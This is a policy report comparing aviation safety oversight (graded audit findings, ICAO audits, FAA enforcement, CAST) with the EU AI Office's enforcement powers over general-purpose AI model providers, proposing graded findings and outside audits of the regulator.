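Belgium's rules for airports offer a more flexible arrangement. FPS Mobility's *GDF14 Guidance 2*, from the federal transport ministry, requires an airport to apply two months ahead for changes that need approval. For some others, it gives the authority three weeks to review a notification before the airport goes ahead. The airport can report the rest afterwards. The AI Office could divide changes in a similar way:

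- **Approval first:** weakening the risk criteria in a Framework, or removing a safeguard on which a Model Report relies.
- **Three weeks' notice:** giving a model major new abilities, tools or autonomy. The developer could proceed after three weeks unless the Office objected and gave reasons.
- **Report afterwards:** minor updates and urgent safety fixes.

Companies rarely need to weaken their criteria at short notice, so requiring approval for such changes would cause little delay. Notifying the Office of new features might not delay a release, because most evaluations should take about four weeks anyway. In the example, the developer could have notified the Office when testing began in mid-May. The Office could then have asked questions while the developer still had time to change the tests.

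A developer might be tempted to classify a large change as minor, or to divide it into several small ones. Aviation authorities address this problem by approving the procedure an airline uses to classify its changes. The AI Office could approve such a procedure for each developer, then check a sample of the changes the developer classified as minor.

Some of this would be possible without a new law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and a review could add a commitment to give advance notice. A requirement to wait for the AI Office's approval would probably need an amendment to the Act, as would any duty to give notice that also bound companies that had not signed the Code.

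## What happens when the regulator finds a fault?

When an aviation inspector finds a fault, the authority grades it, then gives the airline a deadline to correct it or, if the danger is serious, stops the flying. Airlines correct most faults without a penalty. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model hundreds of millions of euros or take the model off the market, but the AI Act gives it no routine way to deal with smaller faults. By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced any fines, formal measures or proceedings against a model provider.

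### Level 1 and level 2 findings

EU air operations rules divide findings into two levels. The British version, the CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*, reserves level 1 for a significant breach that "lowers safety or seriously hazards flight safety". The airline may have broken the regulations, its own manuals or the terms of its certificate. Some faults count as level 1 automatically:

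- refusing to let inspectors into the airline's facilities;
- falsifying documents to get or keep a certificate;
- using the certificate fraudulently;
- having no accountable manager.

Level 2 covers the other breaches. The CAA's *M.A.905 Findings*, on aircraft upkeep, describes these as breaches that "may" lower the safety standard and "may" endanger a flight. Knowingly flying an aircraft with a cracked wing would be a level 1 finding, while a missing signature on a training record would normally be level 2.

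After a level 1 finding, the authority must act immediately. The CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, the equivalent rule for repair organisations, requires it to prohibit or limit the organisation's activities and, if appropriate, to limit, suspend or revoke the certificate. An airline with a limited certificate might lose one route or aircraft type and keep flying the rest. A suspension lasts until the airline has corrected the fault, but after a revocation the airline has to apply for a new certificate.

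After a level 2 finding, the airline can keep flying, but it initially has at most three months to correct the fault. This period should start when the authority notifies the airline in writing, according to the CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*. The authority can extend the period if it has agreed a corrective action plan with the airline. For organisations that manage aircraft upkeep, the CAA's *CAMO.B.350 Findings and corrective actions* makes past safety performance a factor in extensions too.

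Inspectors of repair organisations can also record an "observation" about something that works badly or could lead to a breach. The organisation has to consider it, but has no deadline for acting on it.

### One finding from audit to closure

The auditor at the invented airline found that three captains had flown into the mountain valley without doing the compulsory simulator exercise. None of them had landed dangerously, so a level 2 finding would be reasonable. It might proceed like this:

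| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The authority sends the finding in writing, and the airline takes the three captains off the route |
| 29 March | The airline reports the cause, which is that its crew-scheduling software cannot read the simulator records, and proposes a corrective action plan |
| 5 April | The authority accepts the plan |
| 20 May | All three captains have done the exercise, and the software now blocks any captain who has not |
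| 4 June | The airline sends the training records and the results of a test of the software |
| 11 June | The authority closes the finding, four days before the deadline |

If the airline had only trained the three captains, which it could have done within a week, and then asked the authority to close the finding, the software would have scheduled the next untrained captain in the same way. The rules on aircraft maintenance require a corrective action to address the root cause.

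If the software company could not deliver the change until August, the authority could extend the deadline, perhaps on condition that a manager checked every crew on the route by hand. If the airline produced no acceptable plan, or missed the deadline without an extension, the authority would raise the finding to level 1. It would then have to restrict the airline, most likely by barring it from the valley route. The airline knows this from the start, so the authority rarely has to threaten a fine.

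Another auditor might find the same fault a year later. Sassofia's *EASA Compliance Audit* (2026), a training firm's guide to repeat findings, suggests asking for, among other things, the checks the airline made after the first finding closed, its analysis of the cause, and any requests managers made for money to fix the problem. If the training department had asked for better software and the finance director had refused, the fault would lie with senior management. Sassofia's sample finding therefore concerns the accountable executive's duty to provide resources, and it rises to level 1 if the organisation does not correct it.

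### Repairs and penalties in the United States

The FAA has similarly preferred to have faults corrected since 2015, when it introduced what it now calls its compliance programme. If an airline breaks a rule by mistake and is willing to put things right, inspectors normally agree on a remedy with it, such as more training or a better procedure, then record the remedy and check it later. They turn to legal enforcement when the breach was intentional or reckless, or when the airline does not carry out the remedy.

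The main argument for asking for remedies instead of fining every mistake is that companies that expect fines have a reason to hide their mistakes. This approach works only if inspectors check the remedies. In 2021 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that FAA inspectors overseeing American Airlines had not made sure that the airline's corrective actions dealt with the root causes of its maintenance problems.

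A 2024 law set the maximum civil penalty for a large company at $75,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation. Each flight can count as a separate violation, so at that rate Southwest's nearly 60,000 flights without crack inspections could have cost it about $4.5 billion. It settled for $7.5 million, or about $125 a flight.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed penalties of about $3.1 million against Boeing for breaches that included hundreds of quality failures at the Renton factory and a supplier. The FAA's limit on 737 production was a much more serious sanction.

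EU law also allows large fines in aviation. Under Article 84 of Regulation 2018/1139, the Commission can, at EASA's request, fine a company that holds an EASA certificate up to 4% of its annual income or turnover. It can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 2.5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Most European airlines hold certificates from a national authority instead, so they face penalties under national law.

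### What the Commission can order under Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93*, from its online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a model provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
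- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The European Commission's first power is to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. But Article 53 mostly deals with documentation, copyright and training data, and Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The safety duties are in Article 55, which the provision granting this power does not mention.

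Suppose a developer's Framework promises a monthly test of the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and the developer has skipped the last three tests. This fault closely resembles the airline's failure to train three captains. It is unclear whether the Commission could use the first power to order the developer to resume the tests. To use the second, it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk. It could theoretically use the third, but a court would probably consider a ban disproportionate.

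The Commission might argue that refusing to correct a safety fault also breaches a provider's duty under Article 53 to cooperate with the Commission. This would bring the fault within the first power, but no court has tested the argument. The drafters may also have meant the second power to cover safety. If so, the Commission has no simple order to give a provider that has neglected its own procedures but whose model has not yet caused serious concern.

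Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by changing their behaviour without the Commission finding that they broke the law. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

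### Blocking a model in an emergency

The Commission can act faster in emergencies. Under Article 5 of its implementing regulation, it can order interim measures if a case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

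The Commission can use this power only before it opens formal proceedings. In his comments on the draft, Uuk called that limit arbitrary, because investigations of complex models may take a long time and a danger could emerge during one. He also asked the Commission to state that the power covers models already on the market. The final text keeps the limit and does not include that statement. An official who suspects that a model will become more dangerous therefore has a reason to delay opening proceedings, although the Commission could still ask for the model's withdrawal under Article 93.

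The Commission has a good precedent to cite if a provider objects that an implementing regulation cannot create interim measures because the AI Act does not mention them. In 1980, in a competition case brought by the retailer Camera Care, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them.

It is less clear what would happen if a provider ignored the order. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds for fining a model provider, which include ignoring a measure under Article 93 but not ignoring an interim measure. The Commission could still fine the provider for the original infringement if it proved one.

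### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and request measures without opening formal proceedings. It needs proceedings only for a fine, and they have several steps:

1. The Commission opens the case.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can ask to see the Commission's file, although only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted documents.
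4. The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by a decision.

If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing it. The Commission can reopen the case if the measures do not work, the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or the systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. A request for information or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a developer stopped breaking the rules on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent it a request for information on 1 March 2030, the deadline would move from March 2032 to March 2035.

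A developer can receive a fine long after it has replaced the model involved. Aviation authorities also punish old breaches, but an airline that receives a level 2 finding must start correcting the fault within weeks.

### Is the maximum fine 1%, 3% or 7%?

All three figures appear in descriptions of the Act. Christoph writes that a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model can be fined at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. This is a mistake. Article 101 sets a single maximum for model providers, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It explicitly includes:

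- ignoring a request for documents or information;
- supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. It applies to misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems. The 7% maximum that press reports often quote is also in Article 99, but it applies only to prohibited practices, such as using AI for harmful manipulation.

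The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also applies the 1% maximum to misleading answers to the AI Office, but only when the Office is supervising finished AI systems. A company could therefore face different limits for a false answer about its chatbot and a false answer about the underlying model.

The table applies each limit to a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion.

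| What the company did | Maximum | At €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged in a prohibited AI practice | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| Broke the rules on general-purpose models, withheld information or refused access to a model | 3% or €15 million | €600 million |
| Gave misleading information about a finished AI system | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million |

The Commission could therefore fine this company as much for withholding documents for sixty days as for a serious failure to control its model's risks. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted by Stan, likewise says that refusing an information request "is finable on its own". The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate and take account of the provider's commitments. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

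Small companies have less protection under Article 101 than under Article 99. Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could in theory receive a €15 million fine, more than a third of its turnover, for breaching its duties as a model provider.

Under Article 84 of the aviation regulation, a company the size of the hypothetical AI provider could be fined up to €800 million. Actual penalties in aviation have been far lower. Southwest's $7.5 million settlement was less than 0.1% of its 2007 revenue of about $9.9 billion. The same share of the AI provider's revenue would be around €15 million.

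An airline has more to fear from losing its certificate. An airline with a turnover of €20 billion would lose about €55 million in revenue for each day it could not fly, so in eleven days it would lose as much as the AI provider would pay under the maximum fine. The AI equivalent is a market ban, but the Commission has to justify each one, while an aviation authority must restrict an airline that fails to correct a finding.

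### The penalty without a procedure

Periodic penalty payments work well against a company that refuses to act, because the amount it owes grows every day. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it sets "the fine or periodic penalty payment", which implies that the Commission can impose either. But the article does not state when the Commission may impose periodic payments or how high they can go. The implementing regulation mentions them only in its rules on time limits.

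Uuk pointed out the gap in April 2026, noting that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both contain explicit rules on periodic payments. He asked the Commission to add the missing rules to its implementing regulation, but the final version did not include them. Amending the Act would be safer in any case, since a court might not let the Commission set the limits of its own power to punish.

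European lawmakers have already written daily penalties into the rules for finished AI systems. The AI Omnibus lets the AI Office charge the companies it supervises up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply, for example by refusing an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million after 30 days.

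The Commission could impose one large fine on a developer that refused to let it test a dangerous model. If the developer paid and still refused, the Commission would probably have to start a new case, with new preliminary findings and at least another 21 days for the developer to reply. A very profitable developer might prefer paying the fine to allowing the test.

### What the Digital Services Act suggests about speed

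The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms since August 2023. Christoph considers this enforcement the closest precedent for the AI Office. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that the early cases still led platforms to take their duties more seriously.

The first fine under the Digital Services Act came almost 26 months after the Commission's first letter. The Commission sent X a request for information on 12 October 2023, opened proceedings 67 days later, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. At that pace, a case that began with the August 2026 letters to model providers would end in October 2028. A developer that released four major models a year would have released eight more by then.

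The Commission was much quicker with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. It opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case began.

The Commission has similar tools for AI models. It can make commitments binding under the AI Act and order interim measures under the implementing regulation, so a determined AI Office could settle some cases within months. But TikTok gave up a feature of a secondary app, while an AI developer might have to restrict its most valuable product. The AI Office also has fewer people than the team that enforces the Digital Services Act.

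### The missing step between a letter and a fine

The AI Act lacks a graded response for faults such as the developer's three skipped filter tests. The developer might receive a letter, and then nothing more until the Commission was ready to prove negligence. The airline with three untrained captains had a deadline, a plan to follow and a known consequence if it did nothing.

The AI Office could create one without a new law by publishing a scheme for grading faults:

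- **Level 1:** The model poses a serious danger now, or the developer has refused access or supplied false information. The Commission would immediately consider interim measures or a market restriction.
- **Level 2:** The developer has not done something that the Act requires or its own Framework promises. It would have 30 days to explain the cause and propose a remedy, because three months is long enough to release another model.
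- **Observation:** Something works poorly but breaks no rule. The developer would explain in its next Model Report what it had done about it.

The Office could start with cases where a developer has not done what its Framework says, because these faults are the easiest to grade. It needs only the records to find out whether the developer ran the monthly tests described in its Framework. Deciding whether the developer's criteria for acceptable risk are strict enough requires a standard that does not yet exist.

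Developers could object that a public grade would damage them even if they had corrected the fault, or that they would write vaguer Frameworks to avoid findings. The AI Office could answer the first objection by keeping level 2 findings confidential until the deadline had passed. The second is harder to answer, and would require reviewers to treat a lack of specific, checkable promises as a fault in itself.

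Under Article 93, the Commission could make some of these remedies binding. It could adopt a developer's corrective plan by decision, including the dates, but only if the developer offered the plan as a commitment and the plan addressed a systemic risk. Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to argue that the commitment counts as a measure it had requested, or reopen the case and prove the original infringement.

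Lawmakers could close these gaps with a short amendment extending the rules for finished AI systems to general-purpose models. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company to bring a finished system into compliance within a reasonable period, and the company must report what it has done. The Office can also fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, and it must publish its decisions. Without that amendment, the Office can set a binding deadline for correcting a developer's chatbot, but it has no equally clear power to set one for correcting the safety testing of the underlying model.

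## Who checks the regulator, and would the AI Office pass ICAO's test?

ICAO audits the authorities that oversee airlines and publishes a score for each country. EASA also inspects those in the EU. A bad audit can prevent a country's airlines from opening new foreign routes. No outside body tests the AI Office's technical competence in this way. The Office would fail two of ICAO's eight criteria, licensing and routine surveillance, and would only partly meet the other six.

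### The State Safety Programme

Annex 19 requires a state to manage safety much as an airline does. The state runs a State Safety Programme, which ICAO defines as an integrated set of laws, policies, objectives and activities for managing safety at national level. It has four components, which match those of an airline's SMS:

- Under safety policy, objectives and resources, the state passes aviation laws, sets up and funds an authority, and decides what it wants to achieve.
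- Under risk management, it licenses organisations, investigates accidents and looks for hazards across the whole aviation system.
- Under assurance, it inspects organisations and measures whether safety is improving.
- Under promotion, it shares safety information with its own agencies and with the industry.

The state can see patterns that a single airline cannot. The invented airline knows that air traffic controllers keep its aircraft high before the mountain valley. If the authority finds the same complaint in reports from four airlines at three airports, it can ask whether the controllers' procedures are the cause.

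The state also sets its own safety targets. Suppose it wants fewer aircraft to run off the end of a runway. Such accidents are too rare to show a trend from year to year, so it counts unstable approaches by all its airlines instead. If the rate is 18 per 1,000 landings, it might aim for 12 by 2029.

ICAO changed the rules on safety targets in Amendment 2 to Annex 19, adopted in June 2025 and applicable from 26 November 2026. Previously each state had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", and some struggled to do so. Under the amendment, a state must choose indicators, such as the rate of unstable approaches, but needs targets only "where appropriate". ICAO expects states to take two to five years to develop the necessary skills and meaningful indicators. The new rule is more realistic for a country with poor data, but it also makes it easier for a government to avoid setting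 a target it might miss.

The amendment is stricter in other places. It turns several recommendations into requirements, so a state must now direct its inspections towards the areas of greatest concern and use a method for calculating how many safety staff it needs.

The AI Act does not require the Commission to set safety targets for AI, but the AI Office has begun to look at risks across the whole field. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. The Office could develop this review into an indicator, such as the number of times a year that a model enters someone else's systems without permission.

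### The eight critical elements

A State Safety Programme depends on the state being able to oversee aviation in the first place. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) divides this ability into eight critical elements:

1. **Primary legislation.** An aviation law gives the authority powers of oversight and enforcement, and gives its inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records.
2. **Operating regulations.** Detailed rules put the law and ICAO's standards into practice. A state may adopt another country's rules if it checks that they suit its own industry.
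3. **State system and functions.** The state gives its authority clear tasks, enough qualified staff and adequate money. It keeps the authority separate from any airline or airport that it owns.
4. **Qualified technical staff.** The state sets minimum qualifications for inspectors, trains them throughout their careers and keeps records of the training.
5. **Technical guidance and tools.** Inspectors have written procedures, equipment and current safety information, and the industry has guidance on how to follow the rules.
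6. **Licensing and approval.** The authority makes sure that an organisation meets the requirements before it starts work.
7. **Surveillance.** The authority plans and carries out inspections and audits to make sure that the organisation still meets them.
8. **Resolution of safety issues.** The authority follows a documented process to get problems corrected in good time, and records progress.

The first five elements establish the system and the other three put it to use, so a country with excellent laws and well-trained inspectors can still do badly if those inspectors rarely carry out inspections.

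### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO began mandatory audits of all its members in 1999, after concluding that weak national oversight was one reason states did not fully meet its standards. Since 2013 it has monitored states continuously, using visits, remote document checks and compulsory requests for information.

Auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions about matters such as training records or the certification of airports. The law firm Deneys explains that these cover eight areas, including aircraft operations, airworthiness and accident investigation. ICAO then calculates the state's effective implementation score:

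score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Nigeria's recent airport results show how this works. African Pilot (2026) reports that auditors found 53 unsatisfactory answers in 2023, for a score of about 57%, and that the preliminary score had risen to 95.16% by April 2026. These figures are consistent with 124 applicable questions, with six answers still unsatisfactory in 2026.

The same report gives the global average for all areas as 70.4%, close to the 68.67% average for audit activities in ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. States did much worse on accident investigation, at 56.05%. Anyone can use ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, to compare a country's score with the average.

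The audits also find many problems that need fixing. ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports that 20 audit activities in 2025 produced 2,862 findings, or about 143 each. ICAO closed 985 findings that year.

On 1 August 2026, ICAO added audit questions on how states accept and oversee safety management systems. It trained more than 110 auditors to use them, with practical cases on how to distinguish a process that people use from one that exists only on paper. The FAA's inspectors had to make the same distinction at Boeing.

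A good score does not guarantee good oversight. The United States has long scored well above average, yet its inspectors missed the problems with Boeing's removal records. Scores can also be out of date. The deputy director in charge of the audits has raised the possibility of time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

### What a bad audit cost Thailand

In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in the way Thailand's aviation department certified airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines within months. In June ICAO publicly listed a "significant safety concern" against Thailand, its most serious finding. ICAO uses the term when a state has allowed an organisation to operate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation.

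In December the FAA downgraded Thailand's rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which recertified the country's international airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

ICAO's audit mattered because other countries acted on it. ICAO did not stop any flights itself. The 1944 treaty gives other countries a legal basis to act. According to ICAO, aircraft and crews certified below its standards may fly internationally only with the permission of each state they enter.

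The consequences came more from the safety concern than from the percentage score. They also affected the airlines, including those with good safety records, so the industry had a reason to want a competent regulator. AI developers have no similar reason, because they do not need the AI Office's certificate to sell their models in Japan or the United States.

### EASA's inspections of national authorities

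EASA also inspects the national aviation authorities of EU countries. Its teams examine an authority's files, interview its staff and can visit airlines to see how well the authority oversees them. If EASA inspected the authority that audits the invented airline, the inspectors might take the finding about the three untrained captains and ask why the authority accepted the airline's corrective plan, who checked the new software and whether the authority met its own deadlines.

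A national aviation authority must correct the faults that EASA finds. If it does not, EASA can report the matter to the Commission, which can take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission therefore helps hold these authorities to a technical standard, but its own work on AI faces no comparable inspection.

The European Commission knows how ICAO's audits work. In 2026 ICAO set up a study group to advise on the future of the audits, and it lists the Commission as a member, alongside EASA and countries such as Brazil and Singapore.

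### Scoring the AI Office

Neither ICAO nor the Commission has applied the eight elements to the AI Office, so the verdicts in the table are this report's own. They cover only the Office's supervision of general-purpose models.

| Element | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | The AI Act lets the Commission demand information, test models, restrict them and fine providers, but not enter premises or question staff | Partly met |
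| Operating regulations | Binding rules cover evaluations and fines. The detailed safety measures are in a voluntary Code, and each company writes its own risk criteria | Partly met |
| State system and functions | The Commission alone enforces these rules, so responsibility is clear. Its two enforcement units have only about 71 staff | Partly met |
| Qualified technical staff | Most of the safety unit has a technical background, but no recognised qualification shows who can evaluate a model | Partly met |
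| Technical guidance and tools | Companies have the Code, the Commission's guidelines and a taskforce. The Office has published no method for grading a Framework | Partly met |
| Licensing and approval | A developer can release a model without any decision from the Office | Not met |
| Surveillance | The Office receives updated reports, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a schedule for checking them | Not met |
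| Resolution of safety issues | The Commission can impose large fines and accept binding commitments, but has no routine deadline for correcting smaller faults | Partly met |

Turning these verdicts into a percentage would be misleading, because ICAO asks more than 120 questions about airports alone and its auditors check the answers against the authority's files. An auditor who saw the AI Office's internal procedures might rate its guidance for staff higher, or lower if the procedures did not exist.

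The failure on surveillance is more worrying than the one on licensing. The Office cannot by itself reverse EU lawmakers' decision not to license models, but it can plan its checks. ICAO asks for a documented process that defines and schedules inspections, audits and monitoring, so that the authority looks for faults before they cause harm. The Office could meet much of this with an annual plan that names the developers it will examine, the claims it will test and the staff responsible. It could then see which parts of a Framework nobody had checked, something the FAA could not do for Boeing's production processes.

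It is less clear whether forty safety specialists are enough. The ICAO manual suggests that states unable to employ every kind of inspector keep a small group of experienced staff and bring in specialists from other states, regional bodies or commercial firms. The Commission's plan to appoint outside experts follows the same approach. However, the authority remains responsible for the result, so it needs people who can judge the outside specialists' work.

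ICAO is more cautious about inspectors who work for the companies they inspect. It advises authorities to avoid using them, but accepts that they can help with some tasks if the authority supervises and controls them. Evaluators who take their instructions from a developer would not meet this condition, even if they did excellent work. The AI Office could use their reports as evidence, but not count them as its own surveillance.

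Under the manual, an authority should also be a competitive employer, which the AI Office cannot be while leading developers pay millions. Aviation authorities also struggle to compete with airlines for experienced captains, but the pay gap is much smaller.

Independence is another weakness. ICAO wants regulators to be separate from the organisations they regulate. The EU does not own a leading AI developer, so the Office passes the simplest form of this test. But other units of the Office promote European AI, and restricting a European company's model could conflict with their work. The Commission could reduce this conflict by giving the enforcement units a separate chain of command, as ICAO recommends where a state both regulates aviation and provides services such as air traffic control.

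### Is a test for aviation authorities fair to the AI Office?

ICAO's test may be unfair to the AI Office, because ICAO designed these elements for states that license operators. Its definition of surveillance refers to holders of a "licence, certificate, authorization or approval", and AI developers have none of these. An AI regulator could look incompetent only because lawmakers gave it a different job. ICAO's questions also rest on thousands of detailed aviation provisions, and AI has no comparable set of agreed standards.

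The objection is right about licensing. ICAO leaves out the licensing and surveillance elements when it assesses how a state investigates accidents, because they do not apply, and it calculates scores only from applicable questions. A fair audit of the AI Office could likewise leave out the licensing element.

But it should keep surveillance. EU aviation authorities also oversee operators that have only filed a declaration, such as a company with its own business jet, so an authority can plan inspections without first issuing a licence. The case for surveillance is stronger without a licence, because nobody has checked the organisation beforehand.

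Most of the other elements also make sense for a regulator that does not issue licences. Any regulator that supervises dangerous technology needs legal powers, trained staff, written procedures and a way to get problems corrected. Without agreed safety standards, an auditor's work is harder, but the auditor can still ask whether the Office read a report, tested its main claims and followed up on what it found.

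ICAO has adapted its method for organisations that are not states. Groups of countries can set up regional bodies to help with safety oversight, and ICAO now assesses those that volunteer and pay the costs. It gives each body a score that countries can use to judge how far to trust it with their work. The first assessment under the revised programme, in October 2024, covered the East African Community's safety agency. The AI Office is in a similar position because it supervises models on behalf of 27 countries. A voluntary assessment is a weaker check than a compulsory audit, since a body that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

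### Who reviews the Commission now?

Several EU institutions can examine parts of the Commission's work on AI. The table sets out what each can check.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU courts | Cancel an unlawful decision, change a fine, or rule that the Commission failed to act when it had a duty to | They act only when someone brings a case |
| European Parliament | Question commissioners, influence the budget and, in an extreme case, dismiss the whole Commission | It has no inspectors to test the Office's evaluations |
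| European Court of Auditors | Examine whether the Commission spends money properly and achieves results | It chooses its subjects and has no regular audit of AI supervision |
| AI Board | Advise the Commission on behalf of the member states | It depends largely on the Commission for information about models |
| Scientific panel | Advise on technical questions and warn of systemic risks | The Commission selects its members, and its task is to help the Office |

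The courts are most useful when the Commission does too much. A developer that receives a large fine has the money and motive to challenge it. Nobody has the same motive to complain that the Office left a Model Report unread, and outsiders would rarely know. A civil society group that did find out would struggle to bring a case, because EU law normally requires a decision to affect the claimant directly and individually. On difficult technical questions, judges usually look for clear errors rather than repeat the assessment.

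Parliament has already obtained useful information, including the number of staff in the safety unit. But a member who learns that the unit has 40 people still cannot tell whether those people would notice a poorly designed test for biological risks.

The AI Board and the scientific panel have more expertise, but neither inspects the Office. Uuk reports that the Board's meeting on 18 November covered technological developments, support for smaller companies and member states' experience of applying the Act. The Board also approved new rules under which an elected chair will serve for two years. That could help the Board follow up on earlier questions, but the rules do not make it an auditor.

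The Court of Auditors comes closest to doing what ICAO does. In 2020 it published an audit of the Commission's enforcement of competition law, which found that limited resources restricted the Commission's ability to detect breaches on its own initiative. The Court could examine whether the same is true of the Commission's enforcement of the rules on AI models. Its 2024 report on AI dealt mainly with investment and coordination, and was published before the duties on developers began.

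Article 112 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and to report to Parliament and the member states. The deadline falls three years after the developers' duties began, and the Commission will be evaluating part of itself. The Act is stricter about national authorities, requiring member states to report every two years on whether their AI regulators have enough money and staff.

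### An outside audit of the AI Office

The Court of Auditors could lead an audit and borrow technical staff from government AI institutes outside the EU. ICAO also relies on auditors whom states nominate and lend for short periods. A team of six would put in 60 working days over two weeks. If reviewing one Model Report takes 20 working days, as estimated earlier, the audit would take about as much labour as reviewing three reports, not counting the time the Office's own staff spent answering questions.

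The team could start with a few questions that do not depend on agreed safety standards:

- Who read the last ten Model Reports, when did they finish, and what did they conclude?
- Which of the developers' claims has the Office tested itself in the past year?
- How many of the weaknesses it has found remain uncorrected after 90 days?
- What training did the staff receive before they judged evaluations in a new field?

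The auditors would need to see confidential Model Reports, so they would have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the Commission's outside experts. They could still publish how many reports the Office had reviewed and how many faults remained unresolved without revealing anything about a particular model. If the Office missed its deadlines for improvement, Parliament would have specific evidence when it next questioned the Commission or debated the Office's budget.

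## How closely should regulators and industry work together?

Since 1997, the FAA and US airlines have chosen safety measures together with manufacturers and unions through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). No law requires airlines to adopt the team's recommendations. In the EU, by contrast, independent experts wrote the Code of Practice after consulting AI developers, and the AI Office now meets the signatories in a taskforce.

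### How the American partnership chooses safety measures

In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) for more than ten years, described how it began. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years and urged government and industry to pursue it together.

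CAST has one chair from industry and one from government. In 2007, its members included Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, NASA and the Department of Defense. Members send senior officials who can commit their organisations. Membership is voluntary, but members expect one another to support any measure they agree on.

The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people. One of these was a crash in which the pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. CAST's specialists approached it in four steps:

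1. They took ten well-documented crashes and wrote out the sequence of events in each.
2. They identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems that the official investigators had not always noted.
3. They proposed 106 measures and estimated how effective each would be.
4. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick to introduce, acceptable to the public and achievable without lengthy rule-making.

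Eight projects emerged. Another team proposed 192 measures against accidents during approach and landing, which CAST reduced to five more projects.

The test about rule-making helps CAST act quickly, but it also favours measures that companies will adopt voluntarily. Some important precautions had to be made mandatory. For example, the FAA ordered airlines to install systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain, and it now credits these systems with helping to virtually eliminate crashes in which US airline pilots unknowingly fly into terrain. So a partnership like CAST can add to regulation but cannot replace it.

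### Did fatality risk really fall by 73%?

CAST's original goal was based on the fatal accident rate, which counts a crash that kills one passenger the same as one that kills everyone on board. The team later switched to fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of those on board who died. Two crashes that kill everyone and two that kill nobody add up to two "full airplane equivalents". Dividing that total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random.

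Slides published by ICAO cover 77 US airline accidents from 1987 to 2000, a period with about 118 million departures. The deaths were equivalent to 43.9 flights with no survivors, so the risk of dying on a flight was about one in 2.7 million.

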